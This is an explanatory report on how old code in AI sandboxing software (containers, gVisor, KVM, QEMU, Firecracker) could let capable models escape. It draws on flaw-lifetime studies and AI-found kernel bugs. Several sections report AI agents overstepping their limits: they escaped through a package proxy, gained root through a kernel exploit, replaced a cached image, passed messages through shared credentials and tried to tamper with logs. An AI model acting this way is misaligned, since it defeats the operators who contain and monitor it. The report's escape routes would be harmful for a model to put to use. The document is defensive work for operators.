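# Old code in AI containment infrastructure and the risk that capable models escape through it

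## The software that isolates an AI model

AI containment infrastructure is the hardware and software that limits what an AI model can do to computers and networks while a laboratory trains or tests it. Very little of it is specific to AI. The same operating systems, virtualization programs, container tools and network services run websites and rented cloud servers, and some of them are old. Linux dates from 1991, the machine emulator QEMU from 2003, and KVM, the virtualization code inside Linux, from 2007. The real machine and its operating system are the host. The isolated environment running on it, which engineers usually call a sandbox, is the guest. A program in the guest escapes when it reaches the host or a network that the operators meant to keep closed.

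A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, and letting it act in a loop. A computer then has to run whatever commands the model writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, such commands and code very often need an isolated environment, separate from the process that runs the evaluation. Training creates the same need. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes a research environment in which each training or evaluation run had its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Separate controls governed the network, and their strictness varied with the task.

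Some tests also require the model to attack software. ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the most the model could do. The sandbox therefore has to confine attacks by the least restrained version of a model to their intended target.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, whether it can access the host, and what it can reach over the network. Old code matters mostly for the last two.

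### One request through three kinds of sandbox

A program written by an AI agent cannot operate the disk or network card directly. To open a file or make a network connection, it must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and the privileges of every program. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

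A container is a group of programs that runs on the host's kernel, which isolates the group using rules. Namespaces limit what the group can see, and cgroups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. A container runtime such as runc sets up these rules and starts the program. When the program opens a file, the system call goes straight into the host kernel's code for looking up paths, checking permissions and reading the layered file system that holds the container's files. When it opens a network connection, the connection goes through the host kernel's socket and TCP/IP code, and then through the host's routing and firewall code. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products and read the kernel version from inside each one. The product built on runc returned a version string identical to the host's.

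Operators can add a filter that blocks system calls the workload does not need. But gVisor's developers point out that the kernel under attack also enforces the filter, and that a filter that works for most workloads has to allow most of the kernel's functions.

A userspace kernel is a program that sits between the guest and the host kernel, handles the guest's system calls itself, and passes few of them to the host. The best-known example is gVisor, which Google released in 2018. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it with its own reimplementation of Linux, written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. A companion process, the Gofer, opens files on the host and returns a descriptor for each, a reference the Sentry uses to read and write the file. gVisor's own network code builds packets and sends them through a single raw packet socket.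 gVisor (2020) said this requires no more than three host system calls. The host code a guest can reach is then the interception mechanism, the Gofer, the kernel's handling of raw packets, and the code behind a short list of permitted calls.

gVisor's isolation depends on its settings. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) describes all file input and output as going through the Gofer. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry can now use file descriptors directly, and the directfs option also lets it open files. According to gVisor's *Networking Guide*, a host-networking option uses the host's network code instead of gVisor's own to gain speed.

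A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, such as KVM, uses processor features to run the virtual machine, and a virtual machine monitor, such as QEMU or Firecracker, is the host program that supplies its simulated devices. When the agent's program opens its file, the guest kernel handles the request. If the data is already in the guest's memory, no host code is involved. Otherwise, the guest kernel sends a read request to a simulated disk. The processor leaves the guest, KVM handles the exit, and the monitor works out which part of a disk-image file the request refers to and makes the host system call that reads it. For the network connection, the guest kernel builds the packets, a simulated network card accepts them, and the monitor writes them to a virtual interface on the host. The vhost optimization moves that packet handling into the host kernel, which is faster but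 exposes more kernel code to the guest.

Each simulated device is host code that parses input from the guest, so some developers have reduced the number of devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few of them, built to start fast and expose little host code. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer counted 7 devices in Firecracker, 16 in Cloud Hypervisor and more than 40 in QEMU.

Each of these paths has a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. The attack surface is the part of that base that the contained program can send input to, and it can be much smaller than the whole. For one simple job, Andronchik and Lokhmakov observed 57 different host system calls from the container product, 33 from gVisor and 13 from Firecracker, although the number of calls is a poor measure of how much code each one runs.

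### How much code there is

Published sizes for these components vary in quality. The Linux figure is the best because anyone can reproduce it. The blogger sk ran four counting tools on the first test version of Linux 7.2, from June 2026, and printed the commands in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The available KVM figure is a rounded estimate in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* by Huici, who runs Unikraft, a company that sells virtual-machine hosting. The combined figure for KVM and QEMU comes from a summary of *Firecracker* (2020), the paper that introduced Amazon's monitor to researchers. The early Firecracker figure comes from Jain's *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020).

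| Component | First released | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2-rc1 | 1991 | 32.4 million lines of code; 43.2 million lines in all files | Direct count by sk, June 2026 |
| KVM | 2007 | 200,000–250,000 lines | Estimate by Huici, 2026 |
| KVM and QEMU together | 2007 and 2003 | More than 1 million lines | *Firecracker*, 2020 |
| Firecracker | 2018 | 50,000 lines in 2020; roughly 83,000 in more recent published figures | Jain for 2020 |

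If KVM accounts for a quarter of a million lines of code, QEMU had at least three quarters of a million in 2020. gVisor's security documentation doesn't include a line count, but it does set rules for the code: no system call may pass through to the host unchanged, the Sentry may not contain C code, and any code that bypasses Go's safety checks must be in files with a special suffix. Counting the lines in the exact release being deployed would provide a figure for gVisor and a current one for QEMU. The fastest line-counting tools counted all of Linux in under a minute.

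No single machine runs all 43 million lines of the kernel. Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, noted in January 2025 that drivers make up more than half of the source, and much of that sits in modules that Linux loads only when the matching hardware is present. The driver for AMD graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines. Some code also has fewer opportunities for error. In sk's output, C header files hold about a quarter of the code but only 2.5% of the branching points, because many of them are tables of hardware constants. Excluding unused drivers, processor types and file systems probably leaves a few million lines for one server. The exact amount depends on the build options and the hardware, and an operator can find it only by listing what is compiled in and what is loaded on that host.

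A list of loaded modules can understate the exposure because Linux loads some modules on demand, for instance when a program asks for an unusual network protocol. A guest may therefore be able to reach code that was not in memory when the list was made. Removing a module from the machine, or blocking it by name, is safer than assuming that nothing will load it.

Vendors often compare containers and virtual machines by lines of trusted code. Huici counts 40 million for a container and 250,000 for a virtual machine, a ratio of 160 to 1. The container figure includes every driver for hardware the host does not have. The virtual-machine figure omits the monitor and the host kernel, which includes KVM and which the monitor needs for every disk read. gVisor's developers add that some device emulation inside the host kernel is more complex than a simple system call, and that monitors often run with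 no sandbox of their own. A guest with its own kernel still has far less host code to probe, but the true ratio is much smaller than 160 to 1 and depends on configuration.

### What a real cluster adds

A laboratory runs thousands of sandboxes across many machines, and they share services. gVisor's developers warn that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if the container can reach an exploitable service over the network. The trusted computing base of a cluster therefore includes at least the following:

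| Component | Why the workload depends on it | What its failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator drivers and GPU container tools | Training and running models requires GPUs | Control of the host, since the drivers run in its kernel |
| Storage | Datasets, model weights and container images live there | Reading or altering other runs' data |
| Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes | It starts, places and stops sandboxes | Control of every machine in the cluster |
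| Package proxies and web caches | They let agents install software without open internet access | A path to the internet through the proxy's own connection |
| Logging and monitoring services | Staff learn from them what an agent did | An escape that nobody notices |
| Gateways, firewalls and load balancers | They keep the closed network closed | Traffic in or out that no policy permits |
| Identity and secrets services | They issue the credentials that the other components accept | Entry to any of them under a valid name |
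| Processors and firmware | Every barrier above runs on them | Leaks between guests that no software sandbox can stop |

Supporting accelerators makes it harder to keep isolation software small. When AWS introduced Firecracker, it listed support for accelerators and direct hardware access among the features it had left out. For many tasks, a laboratory can keep the model on GPU machines and send only the model's commands to a microVM. But an agent that trains another model needs a GPU inside the sandbox, along with the driver and its tools. Huici lists two flaws, from 2024 and 2025, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that makes GPUs available inside containers. One exposed the host's files, and the other gave a container higher privileges. NVIDIA has fixed both.

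A package proxy makes a sandbox more convenient to use, but it has a connection to the outside that the sandbox lacks, and it accepts requests from every sandbox. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a package proxy. An agent also replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's cache with one it controlled, though OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran it. Logs also belong in the inventory, because agents can target them too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the same incident tried to tamper with logs.

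### What the designers expected to contain

Some of this software was designed with attackers in mind. Amazon built Firecracker to run arbitrary programs from many customers on shared machines, and gVisor exists to defend against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. But a hostile customer is a person or a small team. Finding a new escape used to take a rare specialist a long time, most people with such skills had easier targets, and investigators could trace the customer's account.

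Laboratories often assumed a smaller threat than that. In August 2025, AISI described the main current concern as agents that damage infrastructure by accident, and listed models that actively attack their sandboxes as a future problem it was researching. A year later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the company's models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards prevent it.

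An agent can search for vulnerabilities for as long as someone pays for the computation, and a laboratory may run a thousand copies at once. An agent may begin such a search without wanting to escape or having been given a security task. According to OpenAI, in May 2026 an agent in training received a spreadsheet exercise that linked to files it could not open. After long reasoning, it attacked the package proxy, one of the few things it could reach, but the attack failed. A laboratory that reserved its strong sandboxes for cybersecurity tests would have run this agent in a weak one.

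The change also weakens a common argument for old code, which is that long use has already exposed the serious bugs. gVisor (2020) applied this argument to the host's packet-handling code, which has had a lot of scrutiny because packets arrive from the internet all the time. The developers hoped that this had left the code well hardened. The argument is reasonable for the people and tools that had searched the code by 2020, but much weaker for a searcher that reads faster and follows up leads a human would have dropped.

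### Latent flaws, unpatched flaws and misconfigurations

A contained program can get out in three ways that call for different work from the defender.

A model may escape through a latent flaw, which is a security bug in deployed code that the maintainers have not yet recognized. A flaw is a zero-day if no fix exists when someone uses it, whether or not the maintainers know about it. The holes in Artifactory that gave OpenAI's agents internet access in July 2026 were latent flaws, so installing updates promptly would not have closed them.

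A model may use a flaw that the defender could have known about, because it is public or already fixed at the source, but that is still present on the machine. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents noticed that the Linux kernel beneath them had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362, and adapted an existing exploit for it. The exploit achieved privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights than a program was given, and gave the agents root, or full control, on the underlying machine.

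A guest may also escape through a misconfiguration, where the software works as written but the operator has given the guest permissions it should not have. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* names two common cases: containers that run with nearly all of the host's privileges, and containers that can reach the control socket of Docker, the program that starts containers on the host. Both occur easily in developer tools and hurried test setups. In a less obvious case, OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same Artifactory credentials so that agents could fetch packages, and agents used the credentials to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw.

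Evidence about one of these routes does not apply to the others. In AISI's tests, published in March 2026, every successful breakout relied on a vulnerability that was already public. By July, it was clear that a fully patched sandbox could still be unsafe. A model can also combine routes in a single chain, using a careless permission to reach a service and a latent flaw to get out of it.

The remedies also differ. An audit can find most misconfigurations, because the defender can compare the actual settings with the intended ones. Known flaws are publicly listed, so the defender's main task is to install fixes quickly. For latent flaws, the defender can reduce the amount of code the model can reach, search for the bugs first, or use defense in depth, which means placing several barriers in series so that no single failure is enough for an escape. How much of that effort is worthwhile depends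 on how many latent flaws remain in the code, a number that has to be estimated because no list of them exists.

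## Estimating how many flaws remain in old isolation code

The best starting point for an estimate is the record of flaws that developers have already fixed. Linux and QEMU developers use Git, which stores every change to the code with its date. This history can show when a developer introduced a flaw and when a developer removed it. The time between those dates is the flaw's lifetime.

Lifetimes give a rough count of what remains. If maintainers fix 20 flaws a year in some component, and those flaws were five years old on average, then about 100 were present at any one time:

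flaws present ≈ flaws fixed per year × average lifetime in years

The rule assumes that developers introduce flaws about as fast as they fix them. If they introduce flaws faster, the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that nobody will ever find, so it is best read as a minimum.

### Bugs of all kinds in Linux

The largest set of bug lifetimes comes from *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026). When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag naming the change that caused it. Qu collected every such tag from April 2005 to January 2026, which gave 125,183 pairs of bug and fix.

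The average bug lasted 2.1 years and the median bug 0.7 years. But 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The oldest, a buffer overflow in code for configuring network cards, lasted 20.7 years. Lifetimes also varied between parts of the kernel:

| Part of the kernel | Bugs | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| SCTP, a niche network protocol | 279 | 4.0 years |
| IPv4 networking | 1,661 | 3.6 years |
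| Netfilter, the firewall code | 1,181 | 2.9 years |
| Networking, general | 6,079 | 2.9 years |
| Memory management | 2,459 | 1.8 years |
| Graphics drivers | 5,212 | 1.4 years |
| BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel | 959 | 1.1 years |

Qu thinks graphics and BPF bugs are found quickly because of dedicated fuzzing, in which a program is fed huge numbers of generated inputs and watched for crashes. Fuzzers handle single system calls well but do worse on network code, where a bug may appear only after a particular sequence of packets. This is a risk for containers because their traffic passes through this code on the host. Race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the exact timing of two operations, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for deadlocks, which get noticed because they eventually freeze something.

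One netfilter bug lasted 19 years. In August 2006, a fix for a deadlock introduced an error in counting references to an object. The error slowly leaked memory and could stop a host from cleaning up its containers. The developer who fixed it in August 2025 reproduced it by running one test in a loop for about 20 minutes. The bug did not allow an escape, but it remained in some of the most heavily used code in the kernel because ordinary use hardly ever triggered it.

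How long a bug lasts also seems to depend on who looks at the code. *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a second analysis of the same data by Qu, found that bugs lasted 0.88 years when their author fixed them and 2.59 years when someone else did. Some of that gap must come from authors catching easy mistakes soon after making them. Still, the people who understood old code are often no longer working on it.

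The study has two limits. Only about 28% of the roughly 448,000 commits that mention a fix carry the tag, and Qu expects the tagged bugs to be more serious than the rest. The data also leaves out bugs that haven't been fixed yet, which makes the lifetimes of recent bugs look short. Bugs introduced in 2022 have an average lifetime of 0.8 years in the data, compared with 9.9 years for those introduced in 2010.

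Qu considers the share of bugs found within a year a fairer comparison. It rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. The 0% is probably an artifact too. Kernel developers only began using the tag around 2013, so a bug introduced and fixed in 2010 would rarely appear. The rise from 31% for 2014 to 69% for 2022 is more believable.

Most of these bugs are not security flaws either, as It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* notes. Only 158 of the 125,183 records include a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. The count is that low mostly because developers seldom write the number in the commit. It's FOSS mentions that 159 CVEs came out for the kernel's C code in a single day. The true share of security flaws is higher than 158 in 125,183, but Qu's data cannot show how much higher.

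The rule still gives a rough estimate. Qu's first sample, which covered only fixes made in 2025, contained 9,876 bugs with an average lifetime of 2.8 years. Multiplying the two gives about 28,000 tagged bugs in the kernel source at any one time, not counting untagged ones. Most of these bugs either are in drivers that a given server never loads or could not help a guest escape.

### Security flaws last longer

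*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the main peer-reviewed work on security flaws alone. The team linked 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them. For 1,171 of these, maintainers or other researchers had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. For the rest, the team used the history of the lines around the fix to estimate when the flaw was introduced. On the known cases, this method overestimated lifetimes by an average of 117 days. Its estimates for single flaws were often off by more than two years, so only the averages are usable.

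Flaws lasted an average of 1,733 days (4.7 years) in Linux and 1,744 days in QEMU. The average was 3.6 years for the 885 Linux flaws with a known origin, but that set leaves out flaws older than the Git history. Either way, security flaws in Linux last roughly twice as long as the average bug in Qu's data, probably because people run into ordinary bugs and report them, while a security flaw may appear only when someone sends input that no normal program would send.

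The public catalog held 340 CVEs for QEMU at the time of the study, when the project was about 17 years old, which works out to 20 a year. With a flaw lifetime of 4.8 years, that rate implies just under 100 undiscovered flaws at a typical moment. A sandbox that enables only a few of QEMU's simulated devices exposes fewer of them.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, at least up to about 5,000 days, so people find about the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year, however old those flaws are. The share that survives *t* years is e^(−t/L), where *L* is the average lifetime. With the Linux average of 4.7 years, 35% of flaws would remain after five years and 12% after ten. An old release therefore becomes safer only slowly if its operator freezes it and installs only security fixes.

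The two studies disagree about how long race conditions stay hidden. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw within Linux, where timing flaws averaged 1,905 days and memory flaws 1,757. Qu sorted bugs by keywords in commit messages and left about 68,000 unclassified. It is plausible that race conditions stay hidden unusually long, but the evidence that this holds for security flaws is weak.

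The same team looked for an effect of modern fuzzing, which spread through open-source projects around 2016. Lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux showed neither the jump the team expected as fuzzers found old bugs nor the fall it expected afterward. In the kernel's USB drivers, researchers reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, after they resumed fuzzing. Later, a different fuzzing method found more flaws in code that others had already fuzzed extensively, so a clean result from one tool is weak evidence that the next will find nothing.

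### Evidence that code gets safer with age

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether fixing flaws leaves significantly fewer to find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that fixing them barely reduces the number left.

A year later, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, examined 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Lines unchanged since before the study period made up 61% of the latest version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities also dated from before the period, so old code contributed flaws roughly in proportion to its size. But the rate of vulnerability reports in that old code fell over the period. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the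 OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, although developers did not necessarily write safer new code.

Google's experience with Android is the best evidence in favor of old code. Google concluded that "the problem is overwhelmingly with new code" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). *Rust in the Android platform* (Google, 2021) reported that about half of Android's memory bugs were less than a year old. From around 2019, the Android team moved new development to memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors, and left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024), and their absolute number fell too. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share was below 20% by late 2025. If the old code had been the main source of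 memory flaws, their number should have stayed high.

Android is close to a real experiment because the old code stayed and the flaws went away. However, Google was also hardening its older code at the same time, and says this may have helped.

Google also states that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Those numbers come from the exponential formula, not from counting flaws in code of different ages. An average lifetime of 4.1 years gives e^(5/4.1), or 3.4, and Google's average of 2.5 years gives 7.4. With the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for Linux and QEMU, the same formula gives about 2.9.

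For very old code, the formula may be too optimistic. If the lifetimes of Linux bugs were exponentially distributed with Qu's average of 2.1 years, fewer than 1% of bugs would last more than ten years, but Qu found that 4.2% did. The missing tags from the early years explain some of the excess. The rest is consistent with people finding the easy bugs first, leaving those that are harder to trigger or are in places where few people look.

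### What "old" means for risk

Qu's long-lived bugs are compatible with Google's falling flaw density. Density is the number of flaws per line, but risk depends on the total number of flaws a guest can reach. A large amount of old code with few flaws per line can still contain more flaws than a small amount of new code.

Vander Stoep puts the historical density of memory-safety flaws in Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million lines. At that density, KVM's 200,000 to 250,000 lines would have contained 200 to 250 such flaws over their history. If all of the code were ten years old, and people had found flaws in it at the usual Linux rate, 24 to 30 would remain. The real number would be higher because KVM's developers keep adding code, and Android's density may not fit KVM. For QEMU, the same method predicts at least 750 flaws, about twice the number in the public catalog at the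 time of the 2022 study. I would trust the rough KVM estimate only as a sign that dozens of flaws remain rather than thousands.

Age by itself also has no effect on the number of flaws. Google explained in 2021 that people find and fix bugs over time, so the number should fall in code that someone maintains but no longer actively develops. Flaws remain if nobody looks for them. Google added that the best tools for detecting memory errors work only if a test triggers the error. The netfilter code that contained the leak had users, maintainers and tests for 19 years, but nobody ran the relevant test for long enough to expose it.

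Old components also contain new code. A guest may be using a KVM feature added last year, for example. For an operator, the worrying parts are new code that few people have tested and old code that few people still use. The code in between that is heavily used and well maintained is probably the safest.

These lifetimes also depend on how fast people searched with the tools they had. Models can search faster, and an OpenAI system has already exploited 948 flaws in Linux. Faster search shortens the time a flaw stays undiscovered and therefore harmless, and it may turn up flaws that the historical record would never have included, though it does not change how many the code contains.

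### The record for hypervisors and container runtimes

Google has paid outsiders to attack KVM since June 2024 through its kvmCTF program (Google, 2024). Participants book time on a virtual machine running on a real server and try to attack the host using a zero-day in KVM itself. Rewards run from $10,000 for a limited memory read to $250,000 for a full escape. *Trick & Treat!* (Vela, 2021) announced that Google would pay $50,337 for privilege escalation through an unpatched flaw in the Linux kernel, the kind of flaw that threatens containers. The offers are almost three years apart, but they suggest that Google considered a KVM escape much harder to obtain.

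In July 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published a flaw called Januscape, which he had used as a zero-day in Google's kvmCTF program. Google paid the full $250,000 reward, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Paganini's *Januscape* (2026) reported that the flaw had been in KVM since August 2010 and affected both Intel and AMD processors. Ubuntu said that it affected every Ubuntu release and that the fix has to go into the host's kernel. The public demonstration only crashes the host, and UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks using the flaw. The flaw was already 13 years old when Google opened the program, and it took up to two more years to come to light despite the reward.

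Other flaws in KVM became public in the same half-year:

- ITScape, published in June, affected KVM on Arm processors and let a guest gain root on the host. It had gone unnoticed for two years, according to Antipov (2026), in *Арендовал виртуалку*.
- Zapscape, published in August, also let a guest run commands on the host as root. Fikar, in *Zapscape*, dates it to 2020, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that kernel developers had merged a fix.
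- CVE-2026-99312, published in November, let a guest read the host's memory on AMD machines. Researchers read 127 GB from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026).

The flaws whose ages are known were 16, six and two years old, which is consistent with both sides of the argument about age. Januscape, Zapscape and the November flaw all involve nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Few sandboxes need this feature, and operators who leave it off avoid that exposure.

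A flaw outside the hypervisor can have the same effect. In August 2026, the hosting company Vercel offered a total of $1 million to anyone who could break its sandbox. Within three days, the security company pwn.ai had found the beginnings of an escape, which it named PwnEscape. According to Yibelo's *PwnEscape*, the flaw was in Linux's network code, not in KVM, and it led to a full escape from guest to host. Vercel rated it the only critical finding of the challenge and worked with other providers on fixes. The flaw would not have qualified for kvmCTF, which pays only for flaws in KVM. An operator who relies on a clean bounty record should check which code the bounty covered.

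QEMU's best-known escape, VENOM, became public in 2015. The flaw was in the simulated floppy-disk controller, in code from 2004 that almost no virtual machine needed.

The container runtime runc is far smaller than any of these, yet its maintainers have repeatedly had to fix escapes. In 2019, CVE-2019-5736 let a malicious container take over the host as root. Another flaw, from 2024, gave containers access to the host's files, and in November 2025 the maintainers disclosed three more flaws at once. Runc is mostly Go code, so we can infer little about it from the Android figures for memory errors in C. Its escapes came from mistakes in how it sets up files and permissions, which a memory-safe language doesn't prevent.

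### Components with no published flaws

A component may have few known flaws because it is good or because nobody has looked hard at it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analyzed a decade of vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. The KVM record of 2026 fits this finding, since one researcher, Kim, found many of the flaws and the code did not get worse between May and July.

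Clean results can also go out of date quickly. *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Firecracker had withstood a similar test only a month before Vercel confirmed a full virtual-machine escape.

An audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence that few flaws remain if it had a good chance of finding each one. Suppose a component contains 50 flaws, and an audit has a 1% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds nothing is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If the audit had a 20% chance of finding each flaw, the chance that it finds nothing would be about 1 in 70,000.

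An operator can estimate the chance that a search finds a given flaw by running it on an older release with known flaws and counting how many it finds. The searcher must not already know about those flaws, which is hard to ensure when the searcher is a model that may have read about them in training. The share of the code that fuzzers reach is another useful measure, and it differs between sandbox products. Without such measures, an operator should assume that a component with no published flaws has about as many per line as similar code that people have searched thoroughly, and possibly more, since nobody has yet removed the ones that are easy to find.

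## What AI models have found in kernels, hypervisors and network code

People and fuzzers found nearly all the flaws behind those lifetime figures. Since 2025, language models have searched much of the same code, and some of the flaws they found were more than 20 years old. Most of their published finds are in operating-system kernels or network services that run inside them, and one is in a virtual machine monitor.

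### Flaws in Linux file sharing

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He used the bugs he had already found there as a quick test of OpenAI's o3 model. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the model led him to a zero-day that an attacker could reach over the network. Heelan used only the model's API, with no tools or agent framework, so the model could read the code but not run it. Linux has included ksmbd only since 2021, so the flaw was at most four years old.

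The discovery of a much older flaw followed in early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, searched the kernel with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can open files and run programs to check its guesses. He found several memory errors that an attacker could exploit remotely, and said in a talk about them, "I have never found one of these in my life before." One of the errors had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a report on the talk. mathewsachin (2026) places it in the kernel's code for NFS, another file-sharing protocol, and dates it to 2003.

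Carlini also had hundreds more candidates that he had not had time to check, some of which may be false positives. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes a program to help open-source maintainers, OpenAI acknowledged that models produce many false positives. Engineers at Trail of Bits, a security company, therefore reviewed every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it.

False positives seriously burden maintainers but do little to protect a sandbox, because an agent in a container can test each suspected bug on the kernel it runs on and drop the ones that fail. Failed attempts may crash the machine or leave traces, which gives the operator some chance of noticing.

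### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, together with an account of a month of security testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple search for bugs. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest rated, and ran the software to test their suspicions. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded those about real but trivial bugs.

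In OpenBSD, the search found a 27-year-old flaw in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The flaw, which OpenBSD's developers have fixed, let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

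The flaw was already in the code in 2006, when Ozment and Schechter found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code were declining. It remained there for another 20 years.

FreeBSD, a related operating system, had a 17-year-old flaw in its NFS server, now public as CVE-2026-4747. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could take full control of it without logging in. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit, with no human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues say that models make it practical to search files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

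OpenAI's models found similar flaws in the same two systems. By June 2026, they had identified a 23-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD's kernel handles semaphores, which programs use to coordinate. The flaw could give an ordinary local user root access. In FreeBSD, OpenAI confirmed 34 vulnerabilities and demonstrated privilege escalation with seven of them.

Linux was harder to attack from outside. Over several thousand scans, Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in the kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defenses. The model did much better from inside the machine, where it produced nearly a dozen exploits that gave a local user root, each combining two to four flaws. In April 2026, a Linux machine was considerably safer from this model if a guest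 could reach it only over the network than if the guest was already running programs on its kernel.

To test how well the model could use known flaws, the same team gave it a list of 100 memory flaws reported in Linux in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain root with them succeeded. The two exploits the team described in detail needed a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not grant, so an operator's settings could block them.

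Anthropic also claims that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across many projects. Fewer than 1% had patches at the time, so outsiders could examine very few of them. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure whether the model exaggerates severity, but the review does not give a false-positive rate for all the candidates. Memory errors are the easiest kind to confirm, since a checking tool detects the forbidden access as the program runs. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, all 112 were real.

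### A flaw in a virtual machine monitor

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in isolation software itself, a virtual machine monitor that is written in a memory-safe language and used in production. Carlini and colleagues did not name the product, because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw in April 2026, and did not say how old the flaw was.

The flaw lets a malicious guest write outside the permitted area of a host process's memory. A guest could easily use it to crash that process, and perhaps use it as one step in a longer attack. Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit, so this was not an escape. A crash ends the sandbox without letting the program out, although it may interrupt other work on the host.

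Memory-safe languages let programmers switch off the safety checks in marked sections of code. A monitor needs such sections because it has to handle the guest's raw memory and communicate with hardware, and the flaw was in one of them. An auditor of a monitor written in Rust can therefore start with the sections marked "unsafe", which are usually a small part of the code.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

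In spring 2026, several serious flaws in Linux became public within a few weeks. Of these, Copy Fail has the best-documented AI contribution. Xint Code, an AI system from the security company Theori, found it in about an hour from a single prompt, according to the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd. The flaw is in AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's cryptography code. A website about the flaw, copy.fail, dates it to 2017 and describes an exploit that gives a local user root on the first attempt every time. The exploit worked on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE.

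Copy Fail is relevant to a common objection to these findings, that many kernel flaws are in modules hardly anyone uses. Few programs need AF_ALG, the interface that exposed the flaw, but standard Linux distributions made it available anyway. Operators who had blocked the interface with a system-call filter, or removed its module, were already protected when the flaw became public. Bugcrowd advised them to patch on their normal schedule, and advised everyone whose untrusted programs could reach the interface to patch within 24 hours. It listed sandboxes that run AI-written code among the systems at highest risk. Copy Fail did not affect gVisor or Firecracker.

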